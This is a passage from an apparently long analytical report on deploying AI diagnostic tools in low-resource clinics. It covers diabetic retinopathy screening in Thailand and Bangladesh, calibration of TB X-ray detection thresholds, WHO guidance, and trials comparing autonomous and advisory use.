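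The researchers began by studying the existing routine. A nurse photographed the patient's eyes and looked at the pictures. Most nurses felt able to tell whether an eye was abnormal but could not grade the severity of the damage. They emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks, and usually received answers one to two weeks later. When a picture worried them, some nurses sent it by instant message and got a reply within days, occasionally within hours. MIT Technology Review reports a total wait of up to ten weeks, which is plausible if it includes the time before a batch was sent. An algorithm that gave an immediate result could therefore be useful.

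In use, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a certain quality, to avoid unreliable results. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. At first, patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses found this particularly frustrating when the eye looked healthy to them.

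They worked around the refusals by retaking the photograph or editing the rejected image. Retakes lengthened visits, which Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, counts among the harms to clinics that already had too many patients. Editing is more worrying because an edited picture is no longer the kind on which researchers measured the system's accuracy, so its grade may be less reliable even when the system accepts it.

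The internet connection was the other bottleneck, because the system analysed images on remote servers. Each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. With one photograph of each eye, uploads would take 2 to 3 minutes per patient, or 2 to 3 hours for 60 patients if the nurse has to wait for each upload. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours. At that rate, screening 60 patients would take 12 hours.

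Patients mostly did not mind that software was reading their eyes. They cared about the wait and the burden of a referral, since a second appointment meant missing work and making a journey that was hard without a car. In response, the researchers changed the referral rule without retraining the model. Eye specialists began reviewing each rejected image together with the patient's records, and the clinic referred the patient only if the specialist thought it necessary. Beede writes that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety.

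The nurses also saw benefits. Some hoped to improve their own grading by comparing it with the system's. Others wanted proof to show doctors who dismissed their readings. "They don't believe us," said one nurse quoted by Beede and colleagues. Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. These remarks count against the fear that a separate image reader must weaken the staff, but they don't show that any of the nurses learned from it.

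Okolo's main criticism is that studying the clinics' existing workflows before introducing the system would have prevented these failures. This is partly fair. Beede's team did do fieldwork before the system arrived, and presents the study as research to complete before any wide release, which is when a developer should discover such problems. But a few days of testing the camera in the darkest clinic would probably have shown that the system rejected images there, without involving any patient's referral. After the study, Google began design workshops with nurses, camera operators and retinal specialists at the next sites, which is close to what Okolo recommends.

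The study has no comparison clinics and cannot show whether patients did better or worse overall. It is also a company's report on its own product, though that makes the unflattering findings easier to believe.

### The accuracy study in the same programme

The results of the accompanying research look much better. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues analysed data from 7,651 patients, followed from December 2018 to March 2020 at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national programme. The system graded each patient's photographs during the visit and recommended for or against referral. A regional retina specialist also read every image as a safeguard. A panel of senior retina specialists provided the reference standard.

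The system's accuracy for sight-threatening disease, the share of all patients it classified correctly, was 94.7%, compared with 93.5% for the regional specialists. Specificity was almost the same, at 95.4% for the system and 95.5% for the specialists. The system's sensitivity was higher, at 91.4% compared with 84.8%, so among 1,000 people with sight-threatening disease it would find about 914 and the specialists about 848. The margins of error for sensitivity overlap a little, but the difference is probably real (p = 0.024).

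One system very probably graded eyes about as well as retina specialists and, in much the same months, left many people waiting or without a grade. Beede's team worked alongside an accuracy study in the same programme, with the same leading Thai ophthalmologist, and the 2022 article covers a period that began in 2018. The dates therefore don't fit a failure in 2020 followed by a repair in 2022.

Both descriptions can be true because accuracy for sight-threatening disease measures whether the system's grades are correct, while a hospital that receives referrals has to plan for everyone who arrives. Although specificity was above 95%, the sites referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) because of retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, poor vision or photographs that the system could not grade.

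In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on the accuracy study, Yuan and Lee (2022) accept the accuracy result but call the practical advantages, such as patients being more likely to attend a referral given on the spot, "implied but unproven". They also point out that retina specialists checked every image in the study, while the human graders in Thailand's ordinary programme are not retina specialists, so a combined system might perform less well in routine use. The clinics had no shared electronic record, slow internet and camera problems, and Yuan and Lee found no tested solution to any of these.

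Thailand has continued with the technology. The Ministry of Public Health's *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand* describes a registered trial that compares AI screening with screening by health personnel. Its planned measures include how many patients follow a referral and how often the system is unavailable. Google reports that its model has supported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide. Google and its licensing partner Perceptra plan about 1 million more in underserved Thai communities. Such counts show that clinics can run the system, but they don't measure how many patients kept their sight because of it.

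### Photographs that nobody can grade

Leaving out rejected images also distorts accuracy figures. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, tested the Google system on stored photographs from the Thai programme and reported its accuracy on 25,326 readable ones. That is a sensible way to compare graders, since no one can grade an unreadable image, but a clinic cannot leave out the patients whose images are unreadable.

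In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have sight-threatening disease. The system rejects the photographs of 200 patients, 20 of whom have the disease, the same proportion as among the rest. For the 800 patients with readable photographs, its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 95%. The system's usefulness to the clinic depends on the clinic's rule for the other 200.

| | Rejected patients left out of the count | Clinic refers all rejected patients | Clinic sends rejected patients home |
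|---|---|---|---|
| Patients counted | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients referred | 108 | 308 | 108 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Specificity | 95% | 76% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 30% | 67% |

All three columns use the same software. If the clinic refers everyone whose picture failed, it nearly triples the number of referrals, and most of the people who travel have nothing that threatens their sight. If it sends them home, it misses 28 people with disease, compared with the 10 expected from the published sensitivity. The specialist review that Google adopted gives results between these two, but a specialist has to review 200 files.

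The real situation is probably worse than the example, because eyes that photograph badly are often diseased. Cataract clouds the view of the retina and is common in LMICs, so *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam* kept ungradable images in its analysis. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* reports that about half of patients with ungradable images have some significant eye problem.

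People also disagree about which pictures are unreadable. In that study, the share that readers called ungradable ran from 3% to 27%, on images from a single programme. *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening* reports that three sets of graders at two Kenyan county hospitals called 89%, 81% and 83% of eye images gradable. Handheld cameras are cheaper and easier to carry to villages, but *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* reports that two human graders could use only about three-quarters of the photographs taken with them. So Google's system was not unusually strict in rejecting a fifth of images. The problem was more that the plan had no good way to handle patients whose images were rejected.

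A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for both the tool's accuracy and the share of all patients, not images, for whom it gave a result. The share of patients can differ from the share of images because most patients have both eyes photographed. If the system rejected a fifth of images, and rejections were independent between eyes, 36% of patients would have at least one image rejected. Poor light and cataract tend to affect both eyes, so the true share would be between 20% and 36%.

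### Why a threshold from elsewhere can fail

TB software nearly always returns a score, so its equivalent problem is choosing a threshold. A manufacturer's suggested threshold reflects the patients on whom the manufacturer tested it. Someone cured of TB years ago may have scars that look like active disease and score high. TB in people with advanced HIV often leaves fainter or unusual marks on an X-ray and can score low. Older people have more lung damage of every kind. Muhammed and colleagues say equipment matters too, and want each product validated locally on the machines a country has, even if it already has American or European approval.

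Programmes judge whether a threshold is good enough against a target product profile, which lists the minimum and ideal properties of a test. WHO's profile for a high-sensitivity TB screening test sets minimums of 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity. A triage test, which sorts people who already have symptoms, must have at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

Lusaka, in Zambia, is a hard setting for such a test. Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating InferVision’s Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia*, ran the CAD product InferRead on 1,890 stored X-rays of people who had given sputum. Nearly all had symptoms, 37% had HIV and 15% had TB. The researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.12, on a scale of 0 to 1, to reach 90% sensitivity. At that threshold, the software marked 65% of people positive and had a specificity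 of 39%. Specificity was only 19% among people who had previously had TB, so about four in five of those without active disease would still have been sent for a sputum test. The AUC was 0.81 overall, 0.71 in people who had previously had TB and 0.77 in people with HIV, though the lower figure for people with HIV could be due to chance.

A programme would need slightly fewer tests. Testing only people who scored above 0.12 took 4.7 sputum tests to find each person with TB, compared with 6.5 if everyone had been tested, but it missed about one case in ten.

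### What one threshold does in Uganda

*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent study of thresholds. Between June 2022 and March 2024, the team screened 52,835 people aged 15 and over, with or without symptoms, in tents near health centres, markets and transport hubs around Kampala. It scored each X-ray with the computer-aided detection product qXR and asked for sputum from people who scored above a threshold. The team first set this threshold at 0.5, as the manufacturer recommended, and lowered it to 0.1 within five months. Of 7,219 people with a valid sputum result, 382 had TB.

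At a threshold score of 0.5, the software had an estimated sensitivity of 79.1% and a specificity of 94.8%. At a threshold of 0.1, these became 89.9% and 83.6%, which is almost exactly WHO's minimum for sensitivity and well above its minimum for specificity. But the programme ran about 83 sputum tests for each case it found among people who scored between 0.1 and 0.5, compared with about 8 among those who scored 0.5 or more.

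The chance of a positive sputum test at the same score also varied by age and sex. Among people who scored 0.9 or above, 37% of those under 40 tested positive, compared with 16% of those aged 40 and over. At that level, 26% of men and 18% of women tested positive. Sung and colleagues therefore tried separate thresholds by age and sex. For each group, they looked for the score at which about 2% of people would test positive, so that every sputum test had a similar chance of finding a case. The thresholds were 0.47 for men under 40, 0.53 for older men, 0.52 for women under 40 and 0.89 for older women.

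The researchers compared this scheme with a universal threshold of 0.65, which had the same specificity and so sent the same number of people without TB for testing. The separate thresholds had a sensitivity of 76.9%, against 75.0% for the universal one, which means finding about 19 more of every 1,000 people with TB. Using them takes almost no extra work, since staff already write down age and sex. The evidence for this gain is weak, though. With groups set at a 1% chance instead of 2%, the gain was similar in size but could easily have been random variation, and the researchers tested their thresholds on the same people they had used to choose them. Moving the universal threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 changed the results far more than dividing people into groups did.

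These estimates also depend heavily on an assumption about people who were not tested, which Sung and colleagues discuss openly. The team did not ask for sputum from the 43,886 people who scored below 0.1. It assumed that 0.1% of them, about 44 people, had TB that the molecular test would have detected. If the true share were 0.3%, Uganda's estimated national figure, the number would be about 132, sensitivity at the 0.5 threshold would fall from 79% to 66%, and the AUC would drop from 0.92 to 0.83.

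Which people were counted also explains much of the contrast with Lusaka. Most of the Ugandans were healthy passers-by with clear lungs, whom software can easily classify as negative, so including them raises specificity. In three earlier evaluations of qXR that included only people with symptoms or abnormal X-rays, its specificity ranged from under 50% to 62% at 90% sensitivity.

### Seven products in seven countries

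Comparing products fairly requires giving all of them the same X-rays. *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven CAD products on X-rays from 3,901 adults who had come to clinics with at least two weeks of cough in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam. The study set each product's sensitivity at 90% and compared specificity.

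Specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%. CAD4TB had the highest, and qXR and INSIGHT CXR also passed the 70% that a triage test needs. For every 1,000 coughing patients without TB, the best product would send 265 for a needless sputum test and the worst 691. Differences of that size weaken the case for treating all approved software as interchangeable and looking only at workflow, because the weakest product would overload a clinic's laboratory even if the clinic's routine were perfect.

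Accuracy also varied by country and by type of patient. Thresholds specific to each population reduced the variation but did not help for people with HIV, people aged 50 and over or people with a history of TB. If sick and healthy people in a group have similar scores, moving the threshold only trades missed cases for false alarms. For these groups, sending everyone for a sputum test or finding a different test may work better than continuing to adjust the software.

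### Running the tool silently first

WHO recommends that programmes calibrate CAD for their own population. One practical way is a silent run, in which the clinic uses the tool on its own patients for some weeks without showing the output to the staff who treat them. The output does not affect care, so a bad threshold harms nobody, and the clinic learns how the tool works with its own machines and technicians.

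The run should include every eligible patient in the order they arrive. Staff log each failed or rejected image with the reason, and someone times the extra steps. The clinic then needs sputum results from enough patients to check the scores. Everyone who scores above a low cut-off, say 0.1, gives sputum, which also ensures that the study doesn't ignore anyone with an alarming hidden score. A random sample of those below it gives sputum too, since otherwise the clinic would have to guess how many cases the tool misses, as in Uganda. According to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, an evaluation of 20,258 eye screening episodes in England supported a similar design, in which software grades first and people then check every positive and a random 10% of negatives.

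If the clinic tests one in ten low scorers and finds two with TB, it should estimate that about 20 of all its low scorers have TB. Small samples make this estimate imprecise. When a sample contains no cases, a rough upper limit on the true share is three divided by the number tested, so after 300 negative results, up to 1% of low scorers could still have TB. In Uganda, whether 0.1% or 0.3% of low scorers had TB changed sensitivity by 13 points, and a programme would have to test several thousand low scorers to tell those two rates apart. One clinic can't do that, but a ministry could pool samples from many. A single clinic can quickly learn how many images fail, how many people score above each level, and what share of those people have TB.

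That is enough to set a threshold that suits the laboratory. Suppose the clinic that can run 40 molecular tests a week X-rays 500 people a week, and their scores resemble those in Uganda. A threshold of 0.5 would send about 27 of them for sputum testing, leaving a third of the capacity unused. A threshold of 0.1 would send about 85, and a queue would form within days. A threshold between 0.3 and 0.4 would use roughly all 40 tests. If the laboratory later doubles its capacity, the clinic can lower the threshold and find more people without buying anything from the vendor.

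A silent run also works for an advisory language-model tool. The software writes a comment on each visit and stores it without showing it to the clinic's staff, and experienced clinicians later compare the comments with the notes. The reference standard is less certain here because two good clinicians may disagree about the right treatment for the same child, so each case needs more than one reviewer.

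An accuracy check at the clinic goes out of date. *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program* reports that sensitivity in Thailand fell between a first and a second round of eye screening as the remaining cases became harder to recognise. A software update or a new X-ray unit can also shift the scores. Even well-prepared research projects may have to revise their settings. Sung and colleagues did so twice in five months, and TB TRIAGE+, a large trial of CAD, also revised its settings. A purchase contract should therefore let the clinic see the raw scores and change the threshold itself, and require the vendor to give notice before changing the software.

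## Deciding whether the tool acts alone or advises a clinician

Once a clinic knows how accurate a tool is on its own patients and has chosen a threshold, it still has to decide whether a result triggers the next step automatically or a clinician judges it first. WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds* (2021), a toolkit for TB programmes, allows the software to "replace or augment" a human reader, so the decision is as much the health service's as the vendor's.

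Mathur and colleagues expected little lasting benefit from tools that work apart from health workers. TB is the strongest challenge to that view, because reading an X-ray for TB is a narrow task that software does well, and many places have nobody else to do it.

### What the choice depends on

| Question | Favours acting alone | Favours advising |
|---|---|---|
| Is a qualified person there to judge the case? | Nobody is on site, or the wait is weeks long | A clinician sees the patient anyway |
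| How narrow is the task? | One disease and one kind of image | Many possible illnesses and treatments |
| Does another test follow? | A laboratory test settles each positive result before treatment | The result leads straight to a drug or procedure |
| Who catches errors? | Staff check a sample of negatives, and patients can easily come back | Only the clinician in the room could notice |
| Who is responsible? | A named programme answers for missed cases | The clinician has the time and skill to make the decision |

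TB screening in adults meets most of the conditions in the middle column, while an LLM that comments on a clinical officer's notes meets almost none of them. The patient might have any of dozens of conditions, and the officer is in the room anyway and may prescribe treatment within minutes, without a laboratory test first.

A confirmatory sputum test corrects the error when the software wrongly flags a healthy person, though it uses up a cartridge and makes the person wait. But if the software wrongly clears someone with TB, nobody tests that person, and the mistake stays hidden until they get sicker. What happens to people with low scores therefore matters. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* distinguishes screening people who have not sought care from triage in a clinic. Fewer than 5% of people in a screening programme typically have TB, compared with 10–20% in triage, and WHO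 notes that missing an illness has different ethical consequences in the two groups. A man who comes to a clinic with a three-week cough still needs care if his score is low. Software can decide alone whether he gives sputum, but it should not send him home without a clinician's judgement.

Faults that shift every score are harder to spot when nobody looks at the films. The simplest safeguard is for one person to check regularly what share of people score above the threshold. Min (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, describes how the Médecins Sans Frontières project in Manila did this while the software chose which people to refer. Staff picked a starting threshold that would refer 35% of people for sputum tests, the share the project's radiologists had referred. Two weeks later the share was 37.5%, so they raised the threshold slightly,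 and they raised it again after eight months.

Responsibility is the condition that health services can most easily get wrong. If a nurse who sees 70 patients a day must sign off every result, an officially advisory tool is in practice acting alone, and the nurse takes the blame for errors she had no time to find. Openly letting the tool act alone may be fairer to staff, provided the health service names who answers for missed cases and who can change the threshold or switch the tool off. None of the studies below compared ways of assigning responsibility, so this is a matter of judgement for now.

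### Why WHO lets software replace a reader

In 2021, WHO recommended for the first time that programmes may use CAD in place of human readers. Its expert group reviewed three independent evaluations of the same three commercial products, without knowing which brand was which. The evaluators set each product to catch about 90% of people with TB and compared its specificity with that of human readers on the same films. In screening, specificity ranged from 23% to 66% for the software and from 14% to 63% for human readers. In triage, it ranged from 25% to 79% for the software and from 36% to 63% for human readers. Because both varied so much from place to place and their ranges overlapped so widely, the group saw little difference between them.

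The group added that the human readers in those evaluations were probably better than those in many clinics, where general practitioners without radiology training often read the X-rays. If so, the comparison understated how much the software would help. But the software screened only for TB, while a doctor reading the same film may also notice a tumour or an enlarged heart. WHO had no data on whether CAD could distinguish between lung diseases.

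WHO called the recommendation conditional and rated the certainty of the evidence as low. The recommendation covers digital X-rays taken from the front or back, and WHO did not know whether it would hold for film X-rays. It applies only to products that do at least as well as the three in the review. To find out which newer products qualify, WHO invited manufacturers in 2024 to submit software for testing on an independent platform run by FIND, a Geneva foundation that evaluates diagnostic tests. EATG reports that the six products WHO approved in June 2025 came out of this process. After four years of new software and studies, WHO listed the recommendation as "Maintained" in a 2025 guideline, with the same wording and conditional strength.

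The age limit follows from the conditions in the table. WHO's *Computer-aided detection* notes that laboratory tests for TB are difficult in children and calls for software that can read children's X-rays. Laboratory tests would therefore be less likely to correct a mistake in an autonomous reading of a child's X-ray. The page also calls for more research on what patients and health workers think of CAD.

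More clinics may soon be able to confirm a positive CAD score on site. The second edition of WHO's guidelines on TB diagnosis adds a class of tests that can be run near the patient in peripheral clinics, and tongue swabs for people who cannot cough up sputum. This could let clinics that were too far from a laboratory use autonomous CAD.

### Whether reading alone gets people treated

WHO's evidence was about accuracy, but a health service also wants to know whether more people start treatment. *Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough* (MacPherson, Webb and colleagues, 2021) reports the PROSPECT trial, which addressed this question in 2018 and 2019 at a public clinic in a crowded part of Blantyre, Malawi. Nurses and clinical officers ran the clinic without physicians.

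The researchers randomly assigned 1,462 adults with a cough to three groups. The first got the clinic's usual care. The second also got an HIV test and help registering for HIV treatment. The third got the HIV test and a chest X-ray, which the software CAD4TB scored on a computer at the clinic. Anyone in this group who scored 45 or more gave sputum for a molecular test on site, and the clinic's TB officer started treatment if the test was positive.

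| Within 56 days | Usual care | HIV test | HIV test and X-ray with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 473 | 492 | 497 |
| Started TB treatment | 5 (1.1%) | 8 (1.6%) | 15 (3.0%) |
| Median days to treatment | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Started on the first day | 0 | 1 | 6 |

On any given day, people in the X-ray group were nearly three times as likely to start TB treatment as those in usual care (hazard ratio 2.86, 95% confidence interval 1.04 to 7.87), though the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost eightfold. The researchers had expected 17% of patients to start treatment, but far fewer did, probably because TB prevention and HIV treatment in Blantyre had improved.

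The headline comparison mixes the effect of the X-ray with that of the HIV test. The X-ray group and the HIV test group differed only in the X-ray, the software and the sputum test that followed. The hazard ratio between them was 1.89 (interval 0.80 to 4.46), which is encouraging but compatible with no effect. There was no group in which staff sent every coughing adult for a sputum test. The software spared fewer people from that test than one might expect, since 305 of the 448 people X-rayed scored above the threshold. MacPherson and colleagues point out that the clinic would have tested a similar share of patients if it had followed national guidelines consistently. Some of the gain, perhaps much of it, may therefore have come from having people whose job was to make sure the tests happened.

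The trial supplied those people. Research assistants without medical training recruited patients at the registration desk, and study radiographers took the X-rays. The testing machine was on site. Of the 305 people with high scores, 279 gave sputum. Twelve tested positive, and all twelve started treatment. For safety, a consultant radiologist also read every film remotely, and the team telephoned patients whose films looked abnormal, which a clinic like this one could not normally do. The software alone decided who should give sputum, but the trial had more staff for this work than most public clinics have.

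The trial also did not settle what should happen to the 267 people who had a high score but a negative sputum test. They returned to the waiting room for ordinary care, and MacPherson and colleagues say any wider programme will need a clear plan for them. Two people in the usual care group and two in the X-ray group still had untreated TB on day 56, so it is unclear whether the extra treatment led to fewer people with undiagnosed TB.

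The HIV test and X-ray together also cost US$19.92 more per person than usual care, while the HIV test alone cost US$3.58 more. The researchers measured benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. At US$1,200 per QALY, about three times Malawi's annual income per person, the estimated chance that the package with the X-ray was worth its cost was 0%, compared with 84% for HIV testing alone.

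The calculation counted only the 56 days of the trial, so it left out most of the possible benefit of treating TB. Over that time both packages gained about 0.004 QALYs per person, or a day and a half of full health. A cured patient may gain decades, and people whom that patient would have infected benefit too. The extra cost was roughly US$1,000 for each additional person who started treatment, which looks much less discouraging. But that figure is based on ten people, and the researchers called for a longer analysis.

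### What a second check adds and what it loses

One compromise between a tool that acts alone and one that only advises is to add a second check between the tool's score and the next step. This check can be another test or a human reader, and recent studies have looked at both.

Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues (2026) report the larger trial, TB TRIAGE+, in *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology* (*The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, July). Teams X-rayed adults in 182 villages in Lesotho and three neighbourhoods in South Africa, whether or not they felt ill. The analysis covered 20,023 people, of whom about 23% had HIV and fewer than 8% reported a symptom of TB.

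Under the simple approach, anyone whose CAD score was above a threshold gave sputum for a molecular test. The alternative added a finger-prick test for C-reactive protein (CRP), a substance in the blood that rises with inflammation. People with very high scores still went straight to the sputum test, but those with middling scores gave sputum only if their CRP was raised. The middle band began below the simple approach's threshold, so the alternative could in principle also find people whom the simple approach would miss. The researchers applied both approaches to every participant instead of dividing people into groups, so they needed fewer people for the comparison.

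They expected the blood test to save money without missing cases, but it did neither.

| | CAD alone | CAD, then CRP for middling scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found, of 73 found by either approach | 69 | 60 |
| Cost per case found | US$5,454 | US$7,486 |
| Cost per person screened | US$20 | US$22 |

Across both countries, adding the blood test cut the number of sputum tests needed from about 4,490 with CAD alone to about 2,770. But this took more than 6,600 blood tests, almost four for each sputum test avoided, and the extra supplies and staff cost more than they saved. Thirteen people with TB had a raised X-ray score but would have gone home because their CRP was normal. The blood test found four people with TB whom CAD alone missed.

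CAD alone found 69 (95%) of the 73 people with TB whom at least one approach identified. Its sensitivity among all participants is unknown, because neither approach called for sputum from about 14,600 of them, and nobody knows how many of those had TB. If 0.1% did, the rate that Sung and colleagues assumed for low scorers in Uganda, there would be about 15 more cases, and CAD alone would have found 69 of 88, or 78%. If 0.3% did, there would be about 44 more cases, and its sensitivity would be 59%. These unknown cases don't affect the comparison between the two approaches, because both would have missed them. The combined approach found about 14% fewer cases than CAD alone.

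The trial also did not compare CAD with a human reader or with no screening. Swiss TPH, the institute that led the trial, titled its announcement *AI-powered X-ray screening proves to be an effective and economical tool* (2026), which somewhat overstates the evidence. Apart from the blood test, the only comparison was with the calculated cost of giving everybody a sputum test, which was US$6,961 per case. CAD alone was about a fifth cheaper per case but would find fewer cases.

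Even with autonomous reading, staff had plenty to do. More than a third of adults in the households were away when the teams came, and over half of those absent were men, who tend to have more TB. Thirty-five people had a "trace" result on the molecular test, meaning it detected too little of the bacterium to be certain. Health facilities retested 21 of them, found TB and treated them. Of the 78 people whose TB the teams confirmed at enrolment, 70 (90%) were on treatment at day 56. The teams could also refer anyone they suspected of having TB, whatever the score, and recorded 102 such suspicions. None of the 86 people they later reached had started TB treatment, though the records of these referrals were poor.

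A radiologist is the more familiar second check. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares software's readings of stored X-rays from 93,319 patients with the reports radiologists wrote at the time. The X-rays were taken between 2022 and 2024 at 39 local hospitals and township health centres in the Chinese city of Yichang. A national register showed that 273 of these patients had laboratory-confirmed TB within six months of the X-ray. The software flagged 229 of them (84%). The radiologists' reports mentioned TB in only 70 (26%), all of whom the software also flagged.

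But the software also raised many more false alarms. It flagged 13,515 patients, while radiologists had suspected TB in 679. TB was confirmed in 1.7% of the patients flagged by the software and 10.3% of those flagged by radiologists. Jiang and colleagues then calculated what would happen under five arrangements.

| Arrangement | X-rays a radiologist reads | Confirmed cases flagged, of 273 | Flagged patients with confirmed TB |
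|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 93,319 | 70 | 10.3% |
| Software alone | 0 | 229 | 1.7% |
| Positive if either flags | 93,319 | 229 | 1.7% |
| Positive only if both flag | 93,319 | 70 | 11.0% |
| Software first, radiologist reads what it flags | 13,515 | 70 to 229 | Unknown |

Jiang and colleagues favour the last arrangement, which would cut radiologists' reading by 85%. How many cases it finds depends on whether the radiologists change their minds. If they judged the flagged films as they had the first time, they would dismiss 159 of the 229 people with TB whom the software had found, and the hospitals would save time but find no more cases. A human check can therefore do harm when the human is less accurate than the software, as Emanuel and colleagues argue about medicine in general.

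The software's lead over the radiologists is probably exaggerated, as Jiang and colleagues partly acknowledge. The radiologists were looking for every kind of illness, in a hurry, while the software looked only for TB. A radiologist who wrote "infection, repeat in two weeks" counted as having missed the case, because the researchers searched the conclusion of each report for "tuberculosis" or similar terms. All 273 patients eventually got a diagnosis, so the software would have sped up diagnosis for 159 people rather than found patients who would otherwise have been missed. Some of its apparent false alarms may have been real cases, though, since nobody followed up the people it flagged.

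A higher threshold would avoid much of the testing. Of the 4,618 patients who scored above 0.75, 189 had confirmed TB. Sending only patients above that score for sputum tests would take about 24 tests per case, compared with 59 for everyone the software flagged, and would still find nearly three times as many cases as the radiologists' reports did. Where sputum tests are available, that seems a better use of the software than asking a tired radiologist to overrule it.

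The gap between software and radiologists appeared in both kinds of facility. The software found 87% of cases in township health centres and 63% in county hospitals. County hospitals see more complicated patients and contributed only 32 of the cases. This result is relevant to the first question in the table, since software seems to add most where the most specialised readers are absent.

### When the specialist is in the building

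Autonomous tools can also help where specialists are present but overwhelmed. Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, tested this at a charitable eye hospital in Rangpur, Bangladesh, where patients come without appointments and three retina specialists can never see them all. The tool, LumineticsCore, grades photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor's review.

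The researchers randomly assigned clinic days to two groups. On 51 days the tool's result determined which patients saw a specialist, and on 54 control days every patient saw one whatever the result. On all the days, operators photographed the eyes of patients with diabetes who had no known eye disease, and the software graded the photographs. On the 51 days, patients with a negative result went home without seeing a specialist, while patients with disease or unusable photographs went on to see one. The doctors and patients did not know which kind of day it was.

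Specialists' clinics completed 1.59 visits per hour by patients with diabetes on the tool's days and 1.14 on the control days, an increase of 40%. The higher figure includes visits that ended with the software's result, as they did for 331 of the 494 participants on those days. Dividing the trial's totals by the hours worked shows that the specialists personally saw about 1.12 patients with diabetes per hour on both kinds of day, so the whole gain in that group came from patients who no longer needed to see them.

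The specialists did see sicker people when the clinic used the tool. Among participants who saw a doctor, the average score for severity of eye disease was 2.8 on days with the tool and 1.1 on days without it. But the clinic scheduled about the same number of treatments per day, 0.61 with the tool and 0.70 without it. Seeing more patients did not lead to more treatment during the trial, and the researchers did not measure participants' sight afterwards.

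The trial also had more safeguards than a routine service might. The software's sensitivity against human graders was about 94%, so it would clear roughly six of every 100 people whose disease needed a specialist. The team asked everyone it sent home to return for a general eye examination in three months instead of the usual twelve. Staff widened every patient's pupils with drops and could take up to three sets of photographs. On days when the tool was in use, under 5% of patients ended up with unusable pictures, a far lower share than in the dark Thai clinics, but photographing each patient took about ten minutes.

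At least one author is affiliated with Digital Diagnostics, the company that makes LumineticsCore. The company had a commercial interest in the result, so the article's general praise for the product should be treated with some caution. The productivity figure is harder to bias because the study assigned days at random and masked the doctors. However, the figure comes from one hospital, and Abramoff and colleagues say that it applies to clinics with an overflowing queue. In a clinic with unfilled appointments, clearing patients faster would mostly leave a specialist with less to do.

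### Acting alone inside a clinic's routine

These studies suggest that "autonomous" and "integrated" are separate choices, and a tool can be either without the other.

| | Built into the clinic's routine | Separate from it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool acts alone | A high X-ray score leads to a sputum test that day, and the clinic's TB officer starts treatment | A van hands out scores and tells people to find a hospital |
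| Tool advises | Comments appear in the record that the clinical officer is already filling in | The officer types the case into a chatbot on a private phone |

Mathur and colleagues' warning about "stand-alone systems" fits the upper right cell best. The Blantyre trial belongs in the upper left, where an autonomous reader was part of a package that got about three times as many people onto treatment. So the general claim that autonomous tools gain little does not hold for TB, at least while trial staff are present to act on the scores. But the TB evidence also supports Mathur and colleagues' broader point, because the software's score was useful only when someone took sputum, ran the test and handed over the drugs. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026), a review, likewise reports that CAD's value depends on threshold calibration, workflow integration and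 confirmatory testing as well as accuracy.

Letting software read the X-ray also changes the jobs around it. Carnimeo's *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* reports interviews and observations from the first months of the Manila project. Staff thought that CAD streamlined their work and let them screen more people, but they found the new division of roles hard at first and needed training and technical support. Residents had mixed views about how far to trust the machine. The interviews show that a buyer who budgets only for the software will leave out costs such as training and support, but interviews with people who work for a project can't show that it works better than an alternative.

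No trial has compared the same autonomous tool inside and outside a clinic's routine, so we can only guess how much integration helps. For now, a ministry can let CAD alone decide which adults give sputum wherever the ministry can also run the tests, but it should keep a clinician involved for anyone who arrives with symptoms.

These studies also don't test whether the gains last. Both TB trials checked on treatment at 56 days, the Bangladeshi trial ran for just over four months, and the Manila figures cover one year of a charity's project. A health ministry could find out fairly cheaply by returning to one of these clinics two years after the outside staff leave and counting how many people it still X-rays, tests and starts on treatment.

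## Following a result through to treatment

A correct result helps a patient only if somebody explains it, the patient reaches the place that offers treatment, staff there see the patient, and treatment follows. In Blantyre, nearly all of this happened in one clinic, and everyone with a positive sputum test started TB treatment. Getting from result to treatment is harder in eye screening. A nurse can photograph a retina in a district clinic, but the lasers and injections that treat diabetic retinopathy are usually in a hospital in a larger town, and the patient often feels well. Much of the evidence on what happens between a result and treatment therefore comes from eye screening.

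### Multiplying the steps

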